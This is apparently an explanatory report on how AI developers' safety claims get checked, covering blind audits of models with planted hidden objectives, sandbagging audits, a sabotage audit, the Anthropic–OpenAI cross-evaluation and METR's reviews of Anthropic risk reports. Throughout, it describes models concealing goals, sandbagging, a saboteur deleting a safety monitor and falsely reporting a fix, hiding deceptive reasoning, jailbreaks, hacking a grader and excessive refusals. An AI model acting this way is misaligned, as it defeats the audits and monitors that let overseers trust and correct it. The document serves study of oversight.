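Some of Carlsmith's readers doubt that success on checkable problems would carry over to uncheckable ones. An AI trained on research that people can evaluate might learn to produce good research, or only research that looks good to people, and the two would differ where people can't check. People can also usually verify a hole that an AI points out in an argument, but they can't easily confirm its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replies that other sciences face similar difficulties, but he accepts that deliberate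 deception would make matters worse. A deceptive AI could behave well whenever people were assessing its trustworthiness, so they would have to rely on checking its output.

The tricks in the April experiment show that conceptual judgement matters even when there is a score, because someone had to realise that a rising score no longer measured progress on the original problem. Wen and colleagues expect designing measures of progress to become the main bottleneck as agents take over proposing and running experiments.

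### The case for using the same model

Companies have good reasons to use their own best model for all these jobs. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* argues that safety research needs automation to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. A weaker checker may fail to follow what a strong new model is doing. In the earlier worked example, halving the checker's error rate reduced false agreement more than switching to a checker from another model family did. A company can also use its own model on an unreleased successor without showing the successor to a competitor.

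Extra capability does little to address a fault that the older model has passed on. Suppose Google had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the student's training answers and then grade the student's summaries of documents from 2026. If Gemini also doubted the date, it might accept the student's doubts as sensible caution. Google DeepMind's researchers could measure this fault because they knew what year it was. For a subtler fault, such as a tendency to excuse a certain kind of rule-breaking, they would have no similarly simple fact to check against.

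A developer could still use its own model for most of the work and look for inherited faults separately. With Google DeepMind's method, for example, it would train two copies of a small model on the same prompts, one with answers from the usual teacher and one with answers from a model in another family, and compare their behaviour. If a fault appears only in the first copy, it probably came from the usual teacher's answers. The developer would need to test for many possible faults, and people or models from outside the teacher's family should suggest some of them.

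## Two experiments with separate teams: a blind audit and an exchange between rivals

A company also has to find faults that nobody suspects. It is hard to tell how well its checkers do this, because nobody can count the faults they missed. One way to find out is to plant a fault in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. Another is to give the model to a rival company and see what faults the rival finds with its own tests.

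### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model a fault. They first trained it on invented documents about mistakes that reward models make, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. Next they trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. It exploited the rest too, so it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. Finally, they trained it to keep this aim secret.

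Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that found the aim had the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and could search its training data. Between them, they studied the model's internal activity, tricked it into revealing information and looked through the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the aim. This suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to establish a success rate. Even if all four had worked under the same conditions, three successes would be compatible with a true rate between 19% and 99%.

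*Blinding* a checker means withholding what the builder knows about the planted fault. Without it, researchers can easily overrate a method, because a clue looks much clearer to someone who knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cheated at programming by writing the expected test results into its code. An automated auditor had a tool for reading the model's internal activity, which picked up patterns related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. Someone who knew about the cheating would have recognised these patterns as a strong clue, but the auditor missed it and kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

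### Automated auditors

People can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity found the hidden aim 13% of the time. Agents often stuck to their first theory, but when the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

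Searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were key to these successes. Bricken and colleagues had used this challenge while developing the agents, so the success rates may overstate how well the agents would do on other models. A different agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, brought out seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, but it produced many doubtful transcripts for a person to review.

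Sheshadri and colleagues tested automated auditors on a much larger set of models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. This produced 56 models. At the end of each investigation, the auditor, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about the model's behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

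| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversations already held by the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

For the three most successful tools, a helper model wrote a wide range of prompts. Without this help, the techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor seldom used them well. The techniques work because a model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may still reveal it in another role. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the auditor made it write messages as a user, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.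 The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism.

Some tools did harm by producing false leads. Models that researchers had pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time investigating these false reports.

None of the three best tools requires the model's weights, which seems to contradict the lesson from the four human teams. But all three require more control over the text the model reads than an ordinary chat window provides, so an outside checker with only chat access would have been limited to the first row of the table. The experiment also didn't test searching the training data, which had been so useful to the earlier agents.

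The success rates also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. Letting the model continue unfinished texts exposed more than 80% of the behaviours taught through documents. For models taught through example conversations and given the stronger secrecy training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group most resembles a frontier model with a fault that arose by accident, so a company can't use either figure to estimate its own audit's chance of success.

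### Telling a dangerous model from an odd one

A checker who knows that a model has a planted fault can do well by suspecting everything. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere made this harder by including harmless models. *Sandbagging* means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. The builders trained two models to sandbag unless the prompt contained a password, and used the password to prove that the models still had the hidden ability. They gave three other models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, that didn't affect their test results.

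The checkers first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers and missed one of the real sandbaggers, which had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers.

The checkers then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models. This helped them find the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by labelling all five as sandbaggers.

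Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend using such training to remove possible sandbagging before measuring what a model can do. An evaluator can do this without knowing which models are sandbagging, but needs permission to train the model.

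Anthropic's checkers did better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide the sabotage. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one deleted the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the problem. The researchers mixed these three models with two harmless ones and ran a lightweight version of Anthropic's usual pre-release audit. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in the real audits, had two hours to review the results and identified all five models correctly.

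On its own, the automated part of the audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two models made no effort to avoid detection, and the audit's notes on individual conversations flagged their sabotage, but these warnings were lost when it averaged the scores and summarised about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

In this experiment, the builders and the checker worked for, or with, the same company, so blinding can provide useful independence without involving outsiders. But builders can plant only faults they have thought of. If everyone at a company overlooks a certain kind of fault, a blind audit among colleagues won't reveal the omission.

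### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compares Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of OpenAI's own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models and would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe how the models behave with weaker safeguards than in normal use.

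OpenAI first tested whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. The Claude models and o3 all had perfect scores when users tried to extract a secret password, and the Claude models did slightly better than o3 when users repeatedly pressed them to break a rule.

Claude did less well on *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's refusal to give harmful help. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were especially vulnerable to harmful requests phrased in the past tense. In another test, the models had to tutor a student in maths without giving away answers. Sonnet 4 tended to accept a claim that the rules had changed, while o3 was more easily swayed by appeals to authority or kindness.

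In tests of factual knowledge without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 answered far more often, so it gave more correct answers but also more false ones. OpenAI thought that Claude's caution made it less useful and that OpenAI's own reasoning models made up too much.

OpenAI also ran 13 simulated tasks, developed with Apollo Research, to see whether models would deceive people or break rules under pressure. One required a model to promise not to use a tool that would help it finish the job, much like a task that Højmark and colleagues later used with o3. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 misbehaved least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies. When o3 planned to lie, it usually said so openly in its written reasoning. Opus 4 often avoided saying so even when it went on to deceive, which would make its reasoning harder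 to monitor.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes), sabotage, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, and o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, for example by giving detailed help with making drugs. OpenAI's own tests also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to jailbreak than its reasoning models. Anthropic and OpenAI reached similar conclusions about these two models using different tests, which is stronger evidence than either result alone.

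### Tests built for someone else's models

Neither company could compare all the models on equal terms. OpenAI warned that it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's and had different access to the two sets. It ran Claude through the public *API*, the connection that paying developers use, and made only minimal changes to its tests.

Many of these tests had started as attacks on OpenAI's models. For the tests of conflicts between developers and users, people had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models break their rules, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. This gave Claude an advantage, because people looking for its weaknesses might have found different conversations. Claude's high score is therefore weak evidence that it is better at following a developer's rules. Anthropic had the same problem with any test it had developed on Claude.

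Because the models differ technically, testing them all with the same setup could also put OpenAI's at a disadvantage by removing a protection they normally have. OpenAI's models accept a separate "developer message", but Claude doesn't, so OpenAI left it out of the comparison. With the message included, o3 scored above 0.98 on the maths tutoring test and GPT-4.1 above 0.75.

Testing unfamiliar models also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's automatic grader. In one jailbreak test, a landlord described his contempt for babies, old people and people with disabilities, and asked how to sound professional and comply with anti-discrimination law. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 recommended lawful criteria that apply equally to every applicant, and the grader marked this as a failure. The grader made mistakes about every model, but more often about Claude. After reviewing many such cases by hand,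 OpenAI concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on this test.

A company that tests only its own models could easily miss this problem. Its graders are always applied to the same style of refusal, so the company has little reason to check how they would score another. If a later model learned to redirect harmful requests instead of bluntly refusing them, the grader might wrongly score it as less safe. Training on those scores could even push the model back to blunt refusals.

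### Why the exchange stayed a pilot

As of late September 2026, the companies had not repeated the exchange, though The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that they came close earlier that year. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), summarising that report, describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would test the other's commercial models through an API and keep none of the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage.

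Rivals have reasons to distrust each other's testing. In August 2025, the month the first results came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* links the ban to an allegation that OpenAI's programmers had broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. A tester has to study a model closely to find its faults, and a competitor can learn a lot by doing so. In September 2026, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* reported that OpenAI was working on safety measures with both rivals, but such cooperation need not include testing each other's models.

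The 2026 deal would have excluded unreleased models, and the 2025 exchange covered only public ones. A rival that finds a fault after release can embarrass the developer or help it improve the next model, but can't affect the decision to release. Competitors have different models, different tests and a commercial interest in finding each other's faults. But they also have a reason to be gentle when each is about to publish a report on the other.

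### Estimating what both sides missed

A blind audit with a planted fault has a known answer, so researchers can count misses and false alarms. In the exchange, nobody knew how many faults the models had, so if Anthropic found nothing wrong with o3 in some area, o3 might have been safe or the tests might have been poor. The exchange did widen the range of tests, because Anthropic tried scenarios that OpenAI hadn't prioritised, such as ones involving bizarre behaviour and whistleblowing. OpenAI took the results as further evidence that its models behave well even in areas it doesn't usually test.

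OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities. This could mean that OpenAI had few blind spots, or that the two companies look for the same things, as we might expect of competitors who read the same research. We can't tell which from the published results.

A future exchange could get closer to an answer by borrowing a method from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish are in a second catch. Suppose a company lists 20 known faults in its model before an exchange. The rival finds 15 faults, and 12 of them are on the list. The rival has found 60% of the known faults. If it is equally good at finding the unknown ones, its 15 faults are 60% of the total, so the model has about

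20 × 15 / 12 = 25 faults

Together the two companies have found 23 faults, which leaves about two undiscovered. This estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for both companies to find, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that many would be, so it should be treated as a minimum. The company would have to give its list to a third party before seeing the rival's results, because it is easy to believe afterwards that you already knew about a fault.

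The companies could also combine the two experiments by adding a few models with planted faults to the exchange. If the rival missed most of these faults, its failure to find one in the real model would be weak evidence that the model had none. People outside both companies should plant the faults, since a company would tend to choose ones it already knows how to find.

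## Company risk reports reviewed by an outside evaluator

An outsider can also check a company by assessing whether the evidence supports the company's argument that its models are safe. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. It usually saw private material, and it published its disagreements and the terms it worked under.

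### METR's ties to AI companies

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. It doesn't accept cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but METR says on its website that they have given it access and free tokens for using their models.

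Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges values the free tokens in the millions of dollars and thinks METR's staff of about 35 is far too small to watch a company with thousands of employees. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

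METR also has an indirect funding tie to Anthropic through the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving supported the Alignment Research Center and later funded a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million, though Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut the connection. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the first risk report that METR reviewed.

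Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, and defines it as holding no equity in the company it evaluates and not depending on that company financially or operationally. METR could replace the free tokens with donors' money, but only Anthropic can grant access to its unreleased models and private documents. This gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which makes it useful to know how often the two have disagreed, and about what.

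### October 2025: a corrected answer

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of *sabotage*, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successor's training data. They concluded that the risk was very low because they judged that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

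For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft of the risk report, an internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team and sample data from its alignment tests. METR sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each. One assumption was that training had never directly penalised the model for reasoning about deception, reward hacking or other misbehaviour.

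Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. METR's request for details led Anthropic to investigate further, find that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revise parts of its report. As Google's accidental penalty showed, such pressure can teach a model to hide its shortcuts instead of giving them up. METR was unlikely to find the problem by reading the draft, because Anthropic's own staff had not yet found it.

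METR agreed that the risk was very low. It disagreed mainly with Anthropic's claim that a model would have to plan any effective concealment in writing, where monitors would probably notice. METR thought that keeping quiet about a bad motive might be simple enough to become a habit that required no planning. It was also unconvinced by the blind audits of a model with a hidden objective, which Anthropic had cited as evidence that its auditors could find such problems. The planted fault was broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding it was weak evidence that the auditors would catch something rarer or more sophisticated.

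Anthropic and METR also disagreed about reward hacking. During training, mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as detected cheating in its code. Anthropic found this reassuring because it expected mentions to fall faster if the model was learning to hide what it did. METR replied that nobody had shown what rates to expect. The Google run gives Anthropic's expectation some support, but it was small and penalized the reasoning directly.

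Anthropic and METR exchanged drafts for about two months. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had improved its report by fixing many of the problems, but a reader who saw only the final documents would have thought Anthropic's original argument was stronger than it was.

### March and May 2026: the right answer for weak reasons

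METR dealt with this in 2026 by publishing reviews of both the original and revised reports, and recommending that people read the review of the original. The first pair of reviews covered a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic again argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR again had an unredacted copy and other private material for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

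METR agreed with the rating, but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 might have behaved better because it realised it was being tested. People had also observed some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and METR suspected that there was more of the same kind. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company deciding whether to release a model, or let its own staff use it, does not yet have that evidence.

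In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of a different risk. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

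METR found that the survey had too few respondents, offered answers that were too coarse and framed its questions badly. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to this kind of question are hard to get. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument itself had a larger gap, because it left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research.

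METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. The report's failure to justify its conclusion is a serious fault, because the same weak survey might have looked just as reassuring for a more dangerous model.

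### August 2026: just under a factor of two

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both dangers, and METR reviewed the two parts separately. In the part on misalignment, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive kinds. Anthropic also included Claude's review of this assessment.

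Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. With that alone, reviewers can assess whether the conclusions follow from the stated evidence, but not whether Anthropic also left something out of the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

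The part on automated research led to a sharper dispute. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for people in computer security, notes that Anthropic rated this risk "low" with less conviction than before because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure. Anthropic therefore needed other ways to estimate how much AI was speeding up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company publicly said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

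METR also had the private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

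A year's worth of progress takes 185 days at 1.97 times the old pace and a little under 183 days at twice the old pace. No company can measure its own research precisely enough to tell the two apart. Suppose the estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.25, which would be good for a quantity like this. The words "not yet" then fail to convey a chance of about 45% that the true figure is above two. Anthropic thought 1.97 was probably too high, but even if we lower the central estimate to 1.8, the chance is still about 21%.

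The factor of two matters because Anthropic had written it into its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the test in the July 2026 version. The test requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that AI caused the acceleration, rather than, say, more computing power.

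Anthropic's public statement is reasonable to defend, since the company's best estimate was below two and it had reasons to think even that was too high. One indicator also doesn't measure overall progress, and the policy requires a judgement about causes as well as speed. But Anthropic had weighed these points in private and still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Someone who read only the public version would have concluded that the company was confident the figure was below two.

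In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But unlike Anthropic, METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public would want to know early that this might have happened.

The review appeared twelve weeks after the report. That week, according to Cotra, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the private material, thought Anthropic had already met the threshold. Her view drew on METR's broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote its review as part of that assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR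 had found most informative.

### A pilot with four companies

All these reviews began with an argument written by Anthropic. In early 2026, METR tried writing the assessment itself. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their secrets it could disclose, and METR then wrote a single public report.

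The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR considered this a real improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some of its reports for approval.

But until a company approved the release of its private information, it could leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. If the company with the worst findings had made such a *silent exit*, the public report would have looked more reassuring, and readers could not have known that a company was missing.

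The companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it acknowledges that this affected the design of the pilot and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. But METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise later in the year, and a reader can't tell how it would have treated the same claims if it had not needed the companies to take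 part again.

### Who controls the text

METR worked under stricter terms for its pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it summarised in September 2026 for Anthropic's system card. Anthropic did not pay for the test but could review and edit the summary. METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text (METR, 2026). Readers of the system card can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

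Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model and its reasoning. METR called its assessment preliminary.

| METR's work | What the company could do to the published text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review, October 2025 | Check it before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
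| Four-company pilot, February–March 2026 | Remove its own private information, or leave silently | Some supporting details disappeared |
| Test before release, summary published September 2026 | Review and edit the summary | METR signed off on the edited text |
| Review, October 2026 | Veto it or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Review, November 2026 | Redact any private information | METR described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |

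Anthropic had more control over METR's September summary and October review than the four companies had over the pilot's public report, so METR's terms did not steadily improve. Anthropic had this control partly because it had engaged the October reviewers before it announced its new policy on outside evaluators. Whether METR was paid also had little to do with how freely it could write. METR was not paid for the Mythos 5.1 test, but Anthropic could still edit the summary.

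A company's power to veto publication can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers know about it while they write. METR reports that in 2025 it understood the publication check as protection for confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. The simplest way to remove doubt about the veto's influence would be a contract that lets the company remove only confidential information.

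### What a reviewer must take on trust

In its reviews, METR has been good at finding faults in reasoning, such as the miscounted survey answer, the failure to consider partial automation and the weak evidence from blind audits. Someone with the public text could have found at least some of these. Access to the private version also let METR find a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it had written internally. A company that expects an outsider to read both versions has a good reason to keep them consistent.

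A reviewer can check a report's argument much more easily than the facts behind it. In 2025, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4, which supported the claim that the new model was not dramatically more capable. METR also had to rely on Anthropic's statement that nobody had reported a relevant breach of its safety policy through the company's whistleblowing channels.

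METR tried to check the answers on its assurance checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR managed only one interview before it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. If one in five of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, a single randomly chosen interviewee would fail to reveal the problem 80% of the time, while ten would all fail to reveal it only about 11% of the time. More interviews would have improved the check with little effort, if employees felt free to speak.

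Anthropic also controlled the choice of reviewer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust was authorised to request an external review of the report but had not done so. If the trust commissioned a review, the people who wrote the report's argument would at least not have chosen its reviewer.

In the reviews of October 2025 and March, May and November 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating but criticised the argument for it. The ratings may have been right. METR's ties to the company may also have made it easier to criticise an argument than to reject a conclusion. We can't tell from the record, because we would expect a year without a catastrophe whether the risk was low or moderate. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic predict its models' performance in advance. A reviewer could compare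 such predictions with the results, which would test the company's judgement much better than agreeing again that the risk is low.

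## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic

METR's reviews all started from an argument that Anthropic had written. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged in September 2026 that this was a weakness. He said that although the company's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). His remedy was to let outsiders work inside the company and look for themselves.

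### Amodei's proposal

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should keep improving their models, but more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, but two things changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them.

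Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments to seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Both would require a way to check compliance, so his plan begins with each company giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

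Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access to the company without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, but Amodei called it "ongoing", and Anthropic could end it because the commitment is voluntary.

Other companies quickly made similar promises. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after the essay, cites posts in favour of embedded evaluators by Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge while giving evaluators very little access. OpenAI has given outsiders some temporary access.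 METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring.

### Accenture and METR

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture's staff will red-team Anthropic's newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's announcement said the money for evaluations should come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet, so Anthropic will pay for them directly.

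Each side's share works out at $200 million or more a year. METR, by comparison, raised $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Accenture could supply far more people than METR, but it is a major customer and business partner of Anthropic, the company it will evaluate. Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In an earlier deal, the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they would be criticising a product their colleagues sell to clients.

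On 15 October, Anthropic announced a quite different arrangement, under which it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

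METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

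### The November assessment

METR had been working inside the company for two months before the announcement. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the first of the two worries in Amodei's essay. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

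METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, this was the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. They would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. An advance that would have taken a year at the old pace would take about nine months at 1.3 times that pace, six months at twice and four months at three times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which is broader than METR's claim about well-specified tasks.

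The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

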